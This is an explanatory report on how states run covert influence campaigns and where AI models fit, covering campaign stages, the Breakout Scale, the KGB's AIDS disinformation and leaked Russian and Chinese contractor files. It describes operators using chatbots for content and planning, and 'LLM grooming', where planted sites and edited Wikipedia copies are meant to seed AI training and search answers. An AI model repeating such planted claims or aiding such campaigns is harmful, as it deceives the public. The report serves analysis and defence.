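# How states would use more capable AI in influence campaigns, and which defences matter most

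## What a state influence campaign is and where AI models fit

An influence campaign is an organised attempt to shape what a public thinks or does while hiding who is behind it. States have run such campaigns for centuries. The Soviet Union called them *active measures*, a term that covered forged documents, front groups and stories planted in foreign newspapers. Much of the work has since moved online, and operators now give part of it to language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write, translate and produce computer code.

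*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) defines an influence operation as an effort to influence public debate or decision-making that relies at least partly on covert activity, which separates it from open propaganda. The material need not be false. In 2016 Russian military intelligence stole and leaked genuine emails from the US Democratic National Committee, using a fake "hacktivist" persona to offer them to journalists. The Atlantic Council (2021), an American think tank, uses a broader definition that covers any state-backed attempt to influence an audience in that state's interest, which would include open state broadcasting. The narrower definition is more useful for questions of defence, because exposure and takedowns (the removal of an operation's accounts, pages or sites by the company that hosts them) mostly work by uncovering something hidden.

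Much of the public record concerns Russia, China and Iran, partly because Western governments and companies do much of the investigating. Nimmo's examples from other countries include a US-funded group that trolled critics of hard-line policy towards Iran until Washington cut its funding in 2019, and accounts in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Egypt and Saudi Arabia that Facebook removed the same year. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes nine operations whose sponsors and operators included Russian state media, Iranian propaganda institutions, UAE officials, an exiled opposition movement and private firms that sell influence to whoever pays. Governments also use these methods on their own citizens.

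### Terms

A *persona* is an invented person whose accounts or byline an operator controls. One example is "Dr Manuel Godsin", whose name appeared on 53 online articles. He supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, and his photograph also appears on a St Petersburg law student's profile. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) found no credible evidence that he exists. A *front organisation* is an institution, such as a think tank, charity or newsroom, that poses as independent while serving its sponsor. One example is the "International Burke Institute", which claimed world-famous scholars as its experts and which ChatGPT users very likely based in Russia promoted on social media. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) sampled 36 articles on its website and traced 34 of them to other publications.

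A *contractor* is a firm that does the work for a fee. The operators described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. A state that outsources spends money and gives up some control, but it can plausibly deny involvement.

*Information laundering* means passing a claim through intermediaries until its origin is hidden and it looks independently confirmed. For example, an obscure news site republishes a state outlet's article without naming the source, and a second site quotes the first. A reader who checks the claim then finds two seemingly independent sources.

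*Attribution* is establishing who is behind an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. An investigator may know which country the accounts came from but not the firm behind them, or know the firm but not its customer. Anthropic traced one network of fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm who had commissioned the articles. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2026), logged 540 incidents of foreign manipulation in 2025 and attributed 29% to Russia and 6% to China. The other 65% were unattributed but showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. The EEAS does not monitor many regions and languages, so these shares do not show how much covert influence each government attempts. *Operational security*, the steps an operator takes to avoid detection and identification, keeps the unattributed share high.

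### The stages of a campaign

Investigators often describe a campaign as a "kill chain", a sequence of steps that a defender can interrupt at any point. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *8 Ways to Stay Ahead of Influence Operations*, adapted his version from seven steps that a New York Times video series had drawn from Operation Infektion, a Soviet campaign of the 1980s. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, set out ten phases, of which an operation may skip several. The phases begin with acquiring accounts and equipment and leave out the sponsor's goal, because outsiders can only guess at it. DISARM, a catalogue of operators' tactics, starts earlier, with planning. A framework for judging what AI changes has to include both the planning and the reporting at the end of a campaign.

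A campaign starts with setting an aim. DISARM's entry on this step calls for clear, measurable, achievable objectives, but state campaigns tend towards large subjects, such as support for a war or a government's reputation, where success is hard to measure. A language model can turn a general wish into a written plan with themes, audiences and a timetable. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT for help with such a plan against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, and ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the sponsor had evidently found the labour elsewhere.

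The operators then study their audience: where people live, how they vote, what they can afford and what divides them. Models are good at summarising polls and local newspapers in languages the operator cannot read, and at sorting records. A commercial platform that Anthropic linked to an Istanbul company used Claude to profile voters in all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. An *agent*, meaning an AI model that carries out a task over many steps with tools and little supervision, could do more. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) projects that agents will map social networks, pick out susceptible communities and follow their conversations around the clock. However, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) points out that grammatically plausible text can still be far from persuasive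 within a particular political culture, and that models still perform unevenly in African languages.

The third stage is building accounts and outlets. Nimmo and Hutchins count anything the operation controls as an asset, from email accounts and SIM cards to bank accounts and office buildings. Models supply whatever can be made up, such as biographies, portraits and reporters' names, and write the code for websites. They do not supply working phone numbers or paid hosting, and they cannot give an account ten years of history and a following.

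AI models save the most labour in producing content. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different readers. The EEAS found AI in 27% of the incidents it recorded in 2025, or 147 cases, up from 41 the year before, but judged much of the material poor and the engagement low. *Cheap Tricks*, by the network analysis firm Graphika, also found that AI helped campaigns produce more content faster, but that the quality was low. Both assessments are based on campaigns that were detected, and crude campaigns are the easiest to detect.

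Refusals and account bans affect this stage only when the operator uses a model hosted by its developer. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how it is used. The Chinese status reports seen by OpenAI mentioned locally run copies of two such models, DeepSeek and Qwen.

Distribution puts the material in front of people, through posts, replies, advertisements, pitches to editors or a friendly radio station. An agent could keep many personas in conversation and test variants of a message against each other, but that doesn't guarantee an audience. OpenAI found six posts on X that had been written in answer to a single prompt. The most seen had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least seen had 57 views and came from an account with 827. The sample is small and the posts weren't randomly assigned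 to accounts, but the most obvious explanation is that views depended mainly on the account's existing audience and little on the text.

Some campaigns now publish material so that AI models will absorb it in training or find it in search, and then repeat it. This is called *LLM grooming* (LLM stands for large language model). It should work best in a *data void*, a topic with so little reliable material that planted material dominates search results and AI answers.

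Last, someone reports the results to the sponsor. According to former employees, the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the St Petersburg company behind Russia's best-known trolling operation, was obsessed with counts of posts, likes and retweets. Chinese operators have used ChatGPT to edit their work reports. A model makes these reports quicker to write and more pleasant to read but not more accurate, and contractors have a strong incentive to inflate their figures. On the Malaysian platform, operators could set how many artificial views each politician should receive, and one request was for a million. A sponsor who uses such numbers to direct the campaign is relying on engagement the contractor generated itself.

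### What "adaptive" means

A campaign is *adaptive* when its sponsor changes aims, channels or methods in response to results, exposure and new tools. People have done this without AI. Nimmo describes the IRA as active on several platforms at the height of its influence in late 2016 and largely confined to one by October 2019, after two years of public exposure. The EEAS reports that Russian networks that targeted Moldova's 2025 election then turned to Armenia's 2026 election, using much the same methods.

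Adaptive software is a narrower idea. The 2026 paper by Schroeder and colleagues sorts AI-assisted operations on a ladder of four levels:

1. Human operators use models to write, translate and vary messages.
2. Many personas keep distinct identities, still under human direction.
3. Agents change messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate objectives and share out the work among themselves.

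The paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous systems are running influence operations at scale, and predicts that mixed teams of people and models will come first. The levels matter because an agent at the third level adapts to whatever it can measure, which is mostly engagement. If engagement is a poor sign of changed minds, the agent will keep getting better at raising engagement rather than at persuading people, until someone with other information corrects it.

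### Reach, effect and the Breakout Scale

*Reach* is how many real people saw the material. *Effect* is what it changed in their beliefs or behaviour. A campaign can easily have wide reach and little effect. News outlets reported that up to 126 million Americans could have seen the IRA's content on Facebook, which reflects the size of the operation but doesn't measure any change in opinions. Schroeder and colleagues (2025) recount that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the IRA's 2016 material on the platform, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

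Nimmo explains why the effect of an influence campaign is hard to measure. Outsiders seldom know what the operators wanted. In May 2016 the IRA secretly organised two opposing rallies in Houston and invited one side to bring firearms. Fewer than a dozen anti-Muslim protesters and about 60 counter-protesters came, and nobody was hurt. Without knowing the sponsor's aim, outsiders can't tell whether the operation succeeded. Measuring a change of opinion also takes polls before, during and after a campaign, but investigators usually discover a campaign halfway through. Many other things also affect opinion on the same subjects. Analysts' frameworks use "impact", "effect" and "effectiveness" in different ways, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*. The literature on generative AI is thinner still. Of 86 papers that the Carnegie Endowment (2025)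 counted, nine claimed to measure impact, all through one-off studies on limited topics.

Nimmo's Breakout Scale sorts influence campaigns into six categories by how far their material spreads from where the operator planted it, which outsiders can observe.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform | A Polish Twitter campaign of 2017 produced 15,000 tweets in minutes and died within hours |
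| Two | It spreads to other communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | "Spamouflage Dragon", a pro-Beijing network, posted on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter; only its own accounts reacted |
| Three | It spreads among several communities on several platforms | OpenAI put the promotion of the Burke Institute at the lower end of this category |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from a fake Iranian site |
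| Five | A celebrity or leading politician repeats it | The musician Roger Waters called the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group, fake, a claim that Moscow and Damascus were spreading |
| Six | It brings a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The DNC leak of 2016 led the committee's chair to resign |

A rating describes an operation at one moment, and the operation can later move up or down the scale. The scale measures spread and potential, and Nimmo makes clear that a politician may repeat a planted claim in a debate and have it rejected. The top category, Six, covers both real-world results and calls for violence, whatever comes of those calls. The Houston rallies rate a Six because of the invitation.

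A more serious difficulty is that the scale is poorly suited to operations that don't seek a large audience. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that depend on going viral, but fits badly where the operator works through personal relationships and community membership. The UAE operation that Anthropic exposed included ghost-written testimony for a session of the UN Human Rights Council, where reaching only diplomats would have been enough. Anthropic rated the operation Three because of its social media accounts, and could not establish whether the testimony had reached its intended audience. If models make patient, one-to-one persuasion cheap, more operations will target small audiences, and a low rating will be less reassuring.

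### The question for the evidence

Schroeder and colleagues (2025) attribute the IRA's poor results to the limits of human staff, who cost money, tire, and can try only so many versions of a message. If they are right, better models remove the constraint. The six posts on X suggest a different constraint, the lack of an audience that trusts the account, and the inflated dashboards suggest a third, a sponsor who cannot find out what worked. A model that writes better prose would not directly ease either of these, though an agent that spends two years making friends in an online community might. The question for the archives, leaked files, exposed campaigns and experiments is therefore which limits on past campaigns better models would remove and which would remain.

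## What Cold War archives show about active measures

The Soviet Union never lacked staff for covert influence work, so its record is a fair test of the idea that a shortage of labour limited such campaigns. The KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, expected every foreign intelligence officer to spend a quarter of his time on active measures, according to a 2009 article by the historian Thomas Boghardt in the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence*. The article covers the KGB's best-known campaign, which blamed the United States for AIDS. Researchers can follow that campaign more closely than most because documents survive in Bulgaria and Berlin and several officers later talked. Researchers have never had access to the KGB's own foreign intelligence archive, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, an interview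 with the historian Douglas Selvage.

### How a service chose and placed a story

Ladislav Bittman, deputy head of the Czechoslovak disinformation department from 1964 to 1966, defected in 1968 and testified to the US Senate in 1971. In his account, officers posted abroad sent ideas home, and headquarters rejected most of them at the first reading. If a proposal passed, its author had to defend it before a panel of specialists who looked for weak points, and the head of the service gave the final approval. Boghardt describes a similar routine in the KGB, whose disinformation unit, Service A, had about 80 officers at headquarters by 1985 and another 30 to 40 at the Novosti press agency. The officers wrote in Russian, and translators put the text into the target language. The service then tried to place the text outside the Soviet bloc, often as an anonymous letter to a newspaper, so that Soviet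 media could quote a foreign source.

The KGB ran hundreds of routine operations a year, using forgeries or agents, and Bittman judged their impact "rather limited". He distinguished them from campaigns that the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, approved itself. In those campaigns, the KGB, the official press, foreign communist parties and front organisations all pushed the same theme for years. Bittman also held that a false story must at least partly match reality or what its audience already believes.

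A language model would speed up drafting and translating but would help less with the panel's job of rejecting proposals. An intelligence service that produced ten times as many proposals would have to judge ten times as many or lower its standard.

### The AIDS campaign

On 17 July 1983 the *Patriot*, a small Delhi newspaper that the KGB had helped to set up, printed a letter from an anonymous "well-known American scientist and anthropologist". The letter claimed that AIDS came from Pentagon experiments at Fort Detrick, an army research centre in Maryland, and warned that the experiments were moving to Pakistan. Much of the surrounding detail was true. Scientists had only just identified the virus and could not yet explain its origin, and the US army had developed germ weapons at Fort Detrick until the late 1960s. But no other outlet picked up the letter. AIDS was not yet an issue in India,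 and the Soviet media did not follow up.

Boghardt has little doubt that the KGB wrote the letter. Its English contains slips typical of Soviet translators, such as "virus flu", and it cites an army procurement magazine that few anthropologists would read. This is good circumstantial evidence, but the earliest document is a telegram the KGB sent to Bulgarian state security two years later, on 7 September 1985. In it, the KGB said it was working to convince foreigners that AIDS came from secret American weapons experiments that had got out of control. The historian Christopher Nehring found the telegram in Sofia, and he and Selvage discuss it in the Wilson Center's *Operation “Denver”*.

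By October 1985, AIDS was a worldwide worry, and the United States had recently accused the Soviet Union of making biological weapons. On 30 October the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* repeated the Fort Detrick claim at length and cited the *Patriot* as a source.

Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist and convinced communist in East Berlin, gave the story scientific cover. He wrote a 47-page pamphlet with his wife Lilli and a colleague, arguing that the Pentagon had spliced the AIDS virus together from two others and tested it on prisoners, who then carried it to New York. Twenty KGB and four East German officers handed out the pamphlet at the summit of the Non-Aligned Movement in Harare, Zimbabwe, in September 1986. Many African journalists and politicians resented the view that AIDS had begun in Africa, which Segal rejected, and newspapers in 25 African countries reported his theory.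 In April 1987, the State Department official Bailey (1987) wrote in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation* that the story had appeared in major newspapers in over 50 countries. By the end of that year, it had appeared in more than 200 periodicals in 80 countries. Two established British newspapers had repeated it uncritically, which would put it at Category Four or higher on the Breakout Scale.

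The first American attempt to expose the campaign backfired. In November 1986 a State Department spokesman announced that the *Patriot* had never printed such an article, but officials had searched back only to January 1984. *Literaturnaya Gazeta* then reproduced the page. American officials had a stronger case when they quoted scientists from the Soviet bloc. When a reporter asked the leading Soviet AIDS expert, Viktor Zhdanov, whether the Americans had made the virus, he called the question ridiculous and suggested that perhaps the Martians had done it.

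In late October 1987 the US Secretary of State, George Shultz, complained to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that Moscow was peddling "bum dope" about AIDS. The Soviet Academy of Sciences then disavowed the theory in the government newspaper *Izvestia*. But another official newspaper repeated the claims on the same day, Radio Moscow broadcast an uncritical interview with Segal in February 1988, and more than a dozen media reports around the world carried the story in 1989. Russia's foreign intelligence service admitted the KGB's part in 1992.

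### The dispute over the Stasi's share

Boghardt gives much of the credit to the Stasi, the East German Ministry for State Security. In his account, its disinformation department supplied Segal with much of his material and probably sent two officers to his flat posing as CIA men, to convince him that his work worried the CIA. It also mailed the theory anonymously to the novelist Johannes Mario Simmel, who put it in a bestseller. Boghardt's main witness for the Stasi's role is Günter Bohnsack, a retired officer of the department.

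Selvage and Nehring are more cautious. Bohnsack's office did not work directly on the campaign, and they think he got its codename wrong, because the Stasi called it "Denver" and the name most accounts use, "Infektion", appears nowhere in the files they searched. A Stasi officer told the Bulgarians in 1986 that his service had drawn Segal to the subject, but Segal always maintained that he had started on his own. Surviving files record one piece of Stasi advice to him before Harare, and it is unclear whether he took it. About 90% of the Stasi's foreign intelligence files disappeared in 1989 and 1990, including the file on Denver.

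Geissler and Sprinkle, in *Disinformation squared* (2013), go further and deny that the story was a Stasi success. Geissler spent more than five years in the Stasi archives and also had access to Segal's papers. The theory had appeared in print around the world before 1986, the date of the earliest Stasi document they found on it. They found no sign that the Stasi directed Segal, and its officers had trouble keeping track of him. The officers also claimed successes they had not achieved and mistook one fiasco for a triumph.

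Such claims are hard to check. Stasi officers claimed to have secretly helped pay for a 1989 West German television documentary that featured the Segals, but the film's makers deny it, and Boghardt found no evidence of direct involvement. Officers who wanted credit had reason to claim a film like that, just as contractors now have reason to inflate their results. The evidence best fits Selvage and Nehring's cautious view that the Stasi very probably helped to copy and distribute the pamphlet, though nobody has shown that it shaped Segal's ideas.

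### What laundering cost

Publishing the letter in India gave the KGB a source that was not obviously Soviet, but 27 months passed before a Soviet article cited it. Some of that delay was probably neglect, since the operation was routine and got no follow-up. Intelligence services already knew the *Patriot* as a Soviet mouthpiece, so the cover could mislead a distant editor but not a rival service.

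Laundering the story through others also meant that the KGB lost control of it. Segal accused Zhdanov of lying and pestered the East German leadership for an endorsement. Kurt Hager, the Politburo member in charge of ideology, kept the theory out of official publications, which helped Segal look independent. Simmel's novel, which Stasi officers counted among their greatest successes, portrayed the two superpowers as equally ruthless, which was not the KGB's message. American conspiracy theorists took up material that the KGB had partly borrowed from earlier American rumours, and the two sides kept citing each other.

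Personas run by an AI agent would be quicker and more obedient than Segal, but they would lack the name, career and sincerity that made journalists listen to him.

### Forgeries and fronts

In July 1983, two forged cables surfaced, purportedly from the US embassy in Rome. They made press reports of a Bulgarian link to the 1981 shooting of Pope John Paul II look like an American plot. The State Department's *Soviet Active Measures* describes how much supervision such work involved. Headquarters or KGB officers in the target country could propose a forgery, specialists prepared it, and a sensitive one might need approval from the Communist Party's Central Committee. American analysts exposed the Rome cables through technical mistakes, including a spelling of "Brasilia" that looked like a transliteration from Russian. A language model would not make that mistake, but forgers also gave themselves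 away by copying outdated numbering from old cables, which better writing would not fix.

Forgeries also came from other states and private pranksters, according to *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications* (Schoen and Lamb, 2012). An Israeli diplomat gave the mayor of New York a fake transcript of American arms talks with Saudi Arabia, and the officials who prepared a public response were told, in effect, to "go away and shut up". In 1983 American officials came close to blaming Moscow on television for a faked conversation between Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher that the British punk band Crass had made.

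The World Peace Council was Moscow's main front organisation for the peace issue. In June 1983 it held an assembly in Prague against the new American missiles that NATO was about to deploy in Europe. Representatives of 1,843 organisations from 132 countries attended, but NATO still deployed the missiles. Many opponents of the missiles needed no prompting from Moscow, which made the front useful but also makes its own contribution hard to isolate. Reagan suggested that manipulators were behind the American movement for a nuclear freeze. When the House intelligence committee published its hearings on the matter, Congressman Edward Boland said that Soviet agents had not significantly influenced the movement.

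The United States also used front organisations. From 1950 the CIA secretly funded the Congress for Cultural Freedom, a Paris-based association of anti-communist intellectuals that held conferences and backed magazines such as *Encounter* in London. Many contributors did not know about the CIA money and believed what they wrote, so the CIA was paying to circulate opinions they already held. Press reports exposed the funding in 1966 and 1967, and two of *Encounter*'s editors resigned. The exposure also gave readers reason to distrust contributors who had been sincere.

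### What the sponsors wanted

In the 1960s many operations aimed to discredit particular people or institutions. East German officers spread stories that West German politicians were former Nazis, and the KGB spread rumours that the CIA and FBI had helped kill President Kennedy. Boghardt thinks the officers often believed the underlying charge and saw the false details as a way of exposing it. According to the defector Vasili Mitrokhin, the KGB was planting stories in bulk by 1975, including 5,510 in the Indian press that year.

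In the 1980s the Soviet Union shifted its emphasis to splitting the United States from its allies. Soviet broadcasts told Turks and South Koreans that American troops were spreading AIDS, in the hope that their governments would send the troops home. The Stasi's 1986 plan for Operation Denver also listed "domestic political controversies in the USA" as a goal. By late 1987 Gorbachev wanted arms control and help with AIDS research, and the AIDS story had become a liability. As the Soviet Union broke up, KGB hardliners tried a new theme, that its collapse would endanger the West.

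### The spending estimates

The usual figure for Soviet spending on active measures is $3 billion a year. It comes from congressional testimony by John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director for operations, who gave it as a conservative estimate for 1980. *Department of Dirty Tricks, Soviet Style*, a press article from the same period, quotes CIA figures of at least $200 million for special campaigns in 1979 and up to 50 KGB technicians working on forgeries.

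These numbers are weak evidence. Soviet leaders drew no firm line between open propaganda and covert work, so a total that includes news agencies and foreign broadcasting will be much larger than one that covers only forgeries and agents. Press reports that repeat the numbers add little support. A CIA memo traced another article on Soviet "dirty tricks" almost entirely to House hearings in February 1980, which Congress had held to alert the public. Some insiders believed that spending tripled or quintupled during the 1980s, but nobody can check this without the KGB's accounts.

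### The Active Measures Working Group

The American response was tiny by comparison. The Active Measures Working Group, an interagency committee led by the State Department, began work in 1981 with fewer than 20 part-time members and no budget. Schoen and Lamb describe the group's "Report-Analyze-Publicize" method. Embassies and information offices abroad sent in suspicious stories and documents, analysts checked them, and the group published what it could prove from unclassified evidence. It concentrated on provable falsehoods rather than ordinary propaganda. After a Soviet news agency official embarrassed the first chairman, Dennis Kux, by picking apart the facts at a press conference, Kux insisted on evidence that would "get a grand jury indictment". Members also travelled to more than 20 countries to show journalists and intelligence services how forgers worked.

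The Active Measures Working Group's reputation rests largely on the State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987), the group's second big report to Congress. Gorbachev brought a marked-up copy to his meeting with Shultz and complained angrily. Soon afterwards he promised to end disinformation, and his officials agreed to regular talks and a fax line for complaints.

Schoen and Lamb conclude that the group hastened Gorbachev's decision, while conceding that he might have reached it anyway. That seems right, but Gorbachev also had his own reasons to respond to the evidence in the report. AIDS was spreading in the Soviet Union, and Washington refused to cooperate on research while the accusations continued. Exposure today gives a government less reason to stop if it wants nothing from its accuser. There is little evidence for Schoen and Lamb's further suggestion that the group drove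 up Soviet disinformation budgets. The group's tally of forgeries rose from four in 1980 to 12 in 1983, but people who have just started looking will find more even if the Soviets are not producing more.

### Did anyone change their mind?

The telegrams in Sofia prove what the KGB intended and whom it asked for help, but not that anyone changed their mind. In 1987 the KGB told the Bulgarians that it had managed to "widely disseminate this version", but this was its own assessment and described only reach.

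In a 1992 survey, 15% of Americans thought it definitely or probably true that a government laboratory had deliberately created the AIDS virus. In 2005, nearly half of African Americans surveyed thought AIDS was man-made. Boghardt cites no poll from before the Soviet campaign, and the suspicion also had other sources. US health officials had left several hundred Black men with syphilis untreated from 1932 to 1972 in order to study them, and some gay Americans were already blaming the government for AIDS in 1983, independently of the Soviet campaign.

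Selvage and Nehring offer a way to partly separate the KGB's influence from rumours that already existed. The earlier rumours blamed the US government in general for AIDS, while the KGB popularised the claim that the virus came from Fort Detrick, so a version that names the laboratory was probably influenced by the KGB. This method can help trace where a detail came from, but it can't explain why people believed it.

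The campaign's gravest possible effect came long after it ended. Thabo Mbeki, South Africa's president from 1999 to 2008, came to believe various AIDS conspiracy theories he came across online, including the Fort Detrick one, and his government delayed effective treatment. By one estimate, the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 additional deaths. It is impossible to say how much of the harm traces back to the KGB, and nothing in the surviving plans suggests that its officers wanted this outcome.

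## What leaked contractor files show about aims and results

Historians waited decades for documents on Soviet active measures, and most came from the archives of Moscow's allies. Since 2024, journalists and researchers have obtained internal files from three contractors that were still at work. The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Moscow public relations firm that runs campaigns for the Kremlin. GoLaxy is a Beijing data company with government and military clients. The third is a St Petersburg network, active in Africa and Latin America, whose members call it "the Company". The files are good evidence of what sponsors ordered but poor evidence of what the campaigns achieved, because contractors wrote many of the reports on results for the people who paid them.

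### How the files surfaced

In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 SDA files to the Munich newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the news site Delfi Estonia. The historian Thomas Rid read them for "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", an article in *Foreign Affairs*, and described them in a podcast, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). In September 2024 the US Justice Department published an FBI affidavit that cited some of the same documents, including notes by the agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, on at least 20 meetings with Vladimir Putin's Presidential Administration. The overlap suggests the files are genuine, though the two sets may share a source. Rid noticed that material about American targets seemed to be missing from the leak, as he would expect if an American intelligence service had released it, but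 he called this speculation.

A second SDA leak came in May 2026. According to JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia's hybrid attacks against Armenia*, hackers appear to have caused it, and an Armenian fact-checking group reported on it first. It is much smaller than the first leak, with 73 files dated from May 2023 to April 2026, many of them screenshots of a workplace chat. In *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show*, Baker and Bengani (2026) checked historical internet records, which would be hard to fake, and confirmed that 42 websites visible in the screenshots had existed. Nearly all had used one Russian internet address that also appears in the files.

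The authorship of each document is less certain. Many have no named author, and in *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination*, the research team gnidaproject thinks other Kremlin contractors also used the chat server. A plan in the 2026 leak may therefore not be the SDA's own.

An anonymous sender sent the Company's files, 76 documents totalling 1,431 pages, to the editor of *The Continent*, a pan-African newspaper. *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026) describes how a group of newsrooms compared the files with public sources and earlier investigations and consulted European security officials. Readers have to take the officials' word, but the expense records and copies of airline tickets would be hard to forge accurately.

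The 399 pages of GoLaxy files surfaced in April 2025, when a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist at Vanderbilt University, a link to them. The university published them as *The GoLaxy Documents* (Goldstein and Benson). The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that when the *New York Times* asked the company for comment, GoLaxy denied everything, and a section on its government relationships disappeared from its website. This suggests real government ties, but it doesn't confirm what the files claim GoLaxy's software can do.

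### How the Social Design Agency's aims changed

The files from the 2024 leak mostly concern the war in Ukraine. The agency wanted Western publics to stop supporting Kyiv and accept terms that suited Moscow. It cloned the websites of real newspapers, and its staff wrote comments to instructions. *Leaked Files from Putin's Troll Factory* (Laine and Morozova, 2024) quotes one instruction to write a comment as a 38-year-old German woman who wants to return to cheap Russian energy. Another project presented Viktor Medvedchuk, an exiled Ukrainian oligarch and friend of Putin, as a campaigner for peace.

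A planning document from May 2023 instead calls for "abandoning overtly pro-Russian messages" and delivering "cognitive strikes" that deepen divisions inside NATO countries, according to Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026), in *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West*. This goal is easier in one respect, because a French voter can be angry at the French government without thinking any better of Russia.

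By 2025 the strikes included staged events. In May, people threw green paint at synagogues and the Holocaust museum in Paris, and in September others left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and Islamic cultural centres in and around the city. A leaked report on the pigs' heads describes six operatives who arrived on 7 September, scouted the sites the next day, delivered the heads the following night and left the country. It includes previously unpublished photographs of the heads before delivery and ends with a long list of news articles about the attack. Three Serbs were convicted over the attack, and the court verdicts attributed it to Russian intelligence. An organiser using the name "Edward Bernays", after a pioneer of public relations, told a Kremlin official that the synagogue attacks were a way to discredit the French authorities. gnidaproject infers from the kind of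 operation he discussed that Bernays is probably connected to Russian military intelligence.

Staged events also brought back the older method of reaching an audience through journalists. Rid observed in 2024 that the SDA's cloned newspaper websites, unlike Cold War forgeries, were not meant to fool journalists. The agency tried to attract its own readers but got few. Reporters have to cover an attack on a mosque because it really happened, and their coverage gives the operation an audience it could not gather itself. A language model can't carry out such an attack, which takes people willing to commit a crime and risk prison.

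The newest aim is to supply the sources that other people consult. *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe* (Blau, 2026) describes a proposal in which the agency admits that its propaganda lacked a "legitimate information source" and suggests founding a research institute in Haifa, run by Israeli citizens with degrees. Setting up the institute and running it for six months would have cost about 8.8 million roubles ($125,000). Content and promotion would have cost another 3 million roubles a month, or about twice as much as the institute itself over the same period. Nothing in the files indicates that the institute ever opened. The other plans of this kind rely on websites, including copies of Wikipedia that the agency could edit, and are meant to influence search engines and AI systems.

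These aims overlap in time. The May 2023 document already recommended organising protests, and the 2026 plans still include openly Russian-themed sites. Some of the apparent change may also come from differences in what leaked. The 2024 files came from the agency's servers, while many of the 2026 files show one senior official's conversations, where sensitive operations would be more likely to appear. The agency probably added new methods and kept the old ones.

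### Aims in Africa and Latin America

The Company sought to change both policies and governments. It grew out of the network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Internet Research Agency. European security sources told Peruchon and Layan that Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, had taken direct charge of it by the end of 2023. An internal paper from that year proposes "a belt of regimes friendly to the Russian Federation" and names the United States and France as the powers to push out. Another passage sets out a scenario for a military takeover in Senegal, which never happened. Other projects targeted businesses, such as foreign mining companies in Mali and Niger.

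The budget for January to October 2024 was about 7.3 million (Peruchon and Layan give the figure in both dollars and euros), or about 730,000 a month. Publishing articles often took more than $300,000 of the monthly budget. The accounts list payments of up to $600 to journalists or outlets in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. The writing itself can't have been worth that much, so the Company was buying a local byline and the readers who came with it, and cheaper text would not have saved it much money.

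### The targets in "Projects 2026"

One file from the 2026 SDA leak, "Projects 2026", lists eight projects with monthly quotas. An English translation is on the blog of the exiled Kremlin critic Mikhail Khodorkovsky, with a warning that nobody has independently verified the figures.

| Project | Monthly target |
|---|---|
| Fake think tank (4 language versions) | 230 texts, 500 images, 300 social media posts |
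| "Opinion-leader circles" | 2,000 planted messages, based on monitoring 10,000 accounts |
| Opinion tracker (France) | 1,000 republished posts, 5 overviews |
| Encyclopaedia-style site (Germany) | 100 edited articles, 100 graphics, 200 search promotions, 500 AI "training" actions |
| AI News (France) | 540 videos |
| Russian Wave (3 sites) | 200 long articles and 200 news items, plus 400 of each adapted for France and Germany |
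| Yerevan First (Armenia) | 200 long articles, 200 news items, 10 videos |
| Encyclopaedia-style site (Armenia) | The same as for Germany |

The totals overstate the amount of original material. Each think-tank site was meant to publish 50 reworked reports from respected institutes, 6 original pieces and 2 longer reports. Across four sites, that makes 232 texts, which the planners rounded to 230, and 200 of them are rewrites of other people's work. One rewritten paper on the English site, the "World Center for Strategic Studies", concluded that Europe was in political and economic crisis, but Baker and Bengani found no such conclusion in the original. The 540 French videos are 90 clips, each adapted for six platforms.

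The German encyclopaedia project had already collected over 200,000 pages, so editing 100 a month would change about one page in 2,000 each month. That may be deliberate, because a copy of Wikipedia is only convincing if most of it is accurate. The Armenian proposal has editors insert their claims into the most-read pages.

The "training" target is the vaguest. The file lists 500 actions a month on six AI platforms, using the edited articles, but doesn't define an action. If 500 is the total, that is about 83 per platform, or five for each edited article. If an action means pasting an article into a chatbot, it may affect only that conversation. Whether planted pages reach the answers other people get is a separate question. The Armenian project has the same target of 500, although Germany has nearly 30 times as many people. The agency seems to have reused a template rather than worked out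 what each country would need.

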